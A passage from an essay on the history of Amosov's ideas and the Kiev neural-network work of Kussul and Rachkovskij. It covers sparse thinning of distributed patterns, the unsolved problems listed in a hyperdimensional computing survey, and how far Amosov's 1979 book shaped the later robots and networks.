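| Wolf beside river | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 3, 4 |
| River beside sheep | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 5, 6, 7 |
| Wolf beside sheep | 1, 3, 5, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 8, 9 |

Without thinning, both scenes switch on all nine units. With thinning, they switch on different sets. The scene where the river lies between the animals switches on units 2 to 7. The scene where the wolf is beside the sheep, with the river elsewhere, switches on 1, 8 and 9 for the pair and 2, 4 and 6 for the river. Each pair uses only three units, the same number as a single item, so the network can combine pairs into larger structures without the patterns growing.

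The thinned pattern also keeps some units from each part. "Wolf beside river" contains unit 3 from the wolf and units 2 and 4 from the river. A search for similar patterns can therefore find the parts of a whole or the wholes that contain a part.

The old idea of levels returns in the companion survey, *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part II* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021), which describes the architecture as a set of modules. Each module handles one kind of information, such as sight, touch or language, at one level of complexity. It builds its patterns from those of lower modules or of modules for other kinds of information, and keeps them in its own long-term memory. The patterns can represent objects, events or feelings.

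The architecture separates two hierarchies that Amosov's levels combined. One goes from part to whole, such as from letters to words to sentences. The other goes from class to instance, such as from "dog" to "spaniel" to a particular spaniel, Rover. In Amosov's 1968 account, a higher model both covers more parts and represents a more general kind of thing.

Thinning builds the first hierarchy, and the memory is meant to form the second. The memory is a network that can restore a whole stored pattern from a damaged or partial one. When it stores many similar patterns, the units that often occur together become strongly linked and form a "core". If it stores patterns for fifty spaniels, the core would hold what most of them share, so nobody would need to add a node for "spaniel" by hand. A "fringe" of weaker units would hold what belongs to only one dog.

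### What remains unsolved

Rachkovskij helped to develop these networks and is a joint lead author of the survey, so its criticisms carry some weight. The main one is that nobody has modelled every part of the architecture. Simulations of how cores and fringes form were still fragmentary. There was also no exact account of how a network should pick out objects and their parts, decide which level an object belongs to, handle an object that belongs to several levels, or represent an object in the same way when it turns or changes size.

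A wheel illustrates most of these gaps. It is part of a car on the road but a whole object in a repair shop, and it looks like a circle from the side and a narrow strip from the front. Amosov's theory had the same gaps. In his 1968 example, model *A* responds to receptors *a* and *b* because he drew the connections that way. The example does not explain how a brain or a machine would discover that the two receptors belong together.

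Kleyko and colleagues also discuss reasoning by analogy, where a program has to find which elements of one story correspond to which elements of another. Pattern-based methods did well at finding a similar story in memory but were weaker at matching the elements, because rival interpretations did not compete. Amosov had made competition between models central to his account of thought, but the newer networks did not yet include it for this task. Another bottleneck was turning text, speech or pictures into the structured descriptions that such programs need.

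According to the survey, the wider family of methods still had a considerable way to go before anyone could show that they scale to real-world problems. Scale had been this architecture's selling point. In 2000, Rachkovskij and Kussul wrote that the architecture offered promise for a full-sized model of the real world, but two decades later that promise was still mostly untested. By then, according to the survey, researchers were developing similar ideas in deep neural networks.

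### Did the 1979 book influence the engineering?

*Algorithms of the Mind* cannot have inspired the M-networks or TAIR, which came before it. MALYSH dates from the same year as the book, but its purpose followed from TAIR's shortcomings. STAR and MAVR came later and, according to the department's history, arose from the needs of a transport robot and an order from the military. That history treats the 1965 book as the founding work and mentions the 1979 book only in a list of works that developed the earlier ideas.

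The account of Amosov's objection also suggests that Kussul, rather than a new book by Amosov, set the direction of the robot work. It comes from a department that honours Amosov and had no obvious reason to invent it. Kussul's doctoral dissertation, on neuron-like networks for controlling robots, followed in 1980.

However, Rachkovskij and Kussul cite the 1979 book, along with *Automata and Intelligent Behavior*, *Neurocomputers and Intelligent Robots* and the 1967 English edition of the first book. So the people who designed the later networks knew the 1979 book and thought it worth citing twenty-one years later, though the citation doesn't show what they took from it.

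The term "functional act" is a better clue. Kleyko and colleagues report that work on associative-projective networks describes an agent's behaviour in functional acts, each consisting of the current situation, an action and the resulting situation, together with evaluations and costs. Amosov used the phrase only in passing in 1968, but in his later account it became the basic unit of thought. An agent that stores such acts can look up an action's likely result and how good or costly it would be, which is a simplified version of his forecasting, evaluation and planning.

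Even this is not conclusive. Other researchers in artificial intelligence use nearly the same structure of context, action and result under the name "schema", and Kussul could have learned Amosov's version in person. Kussul worked with Amosov on the SUT in 1969, and he and Fomenko co-authored both the 1973 paper on semantic networks and the TAIR paper. The shared theory and staff would explain most of the resemblance even if the book had no influence.

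The department's researchers have continued to credit Amosov in general terms. Kasatkina, Kasatkin and colleagues (2013) called their article on neural technologies *The implementation of the ideas of Academician N. M. Amosov*. The 1979 book's most likely influence is on how the department's researchers described what an intelligent agent has to do. The robots' circuits and the later networks' sparse patterns came from Kussul and his colleagues.
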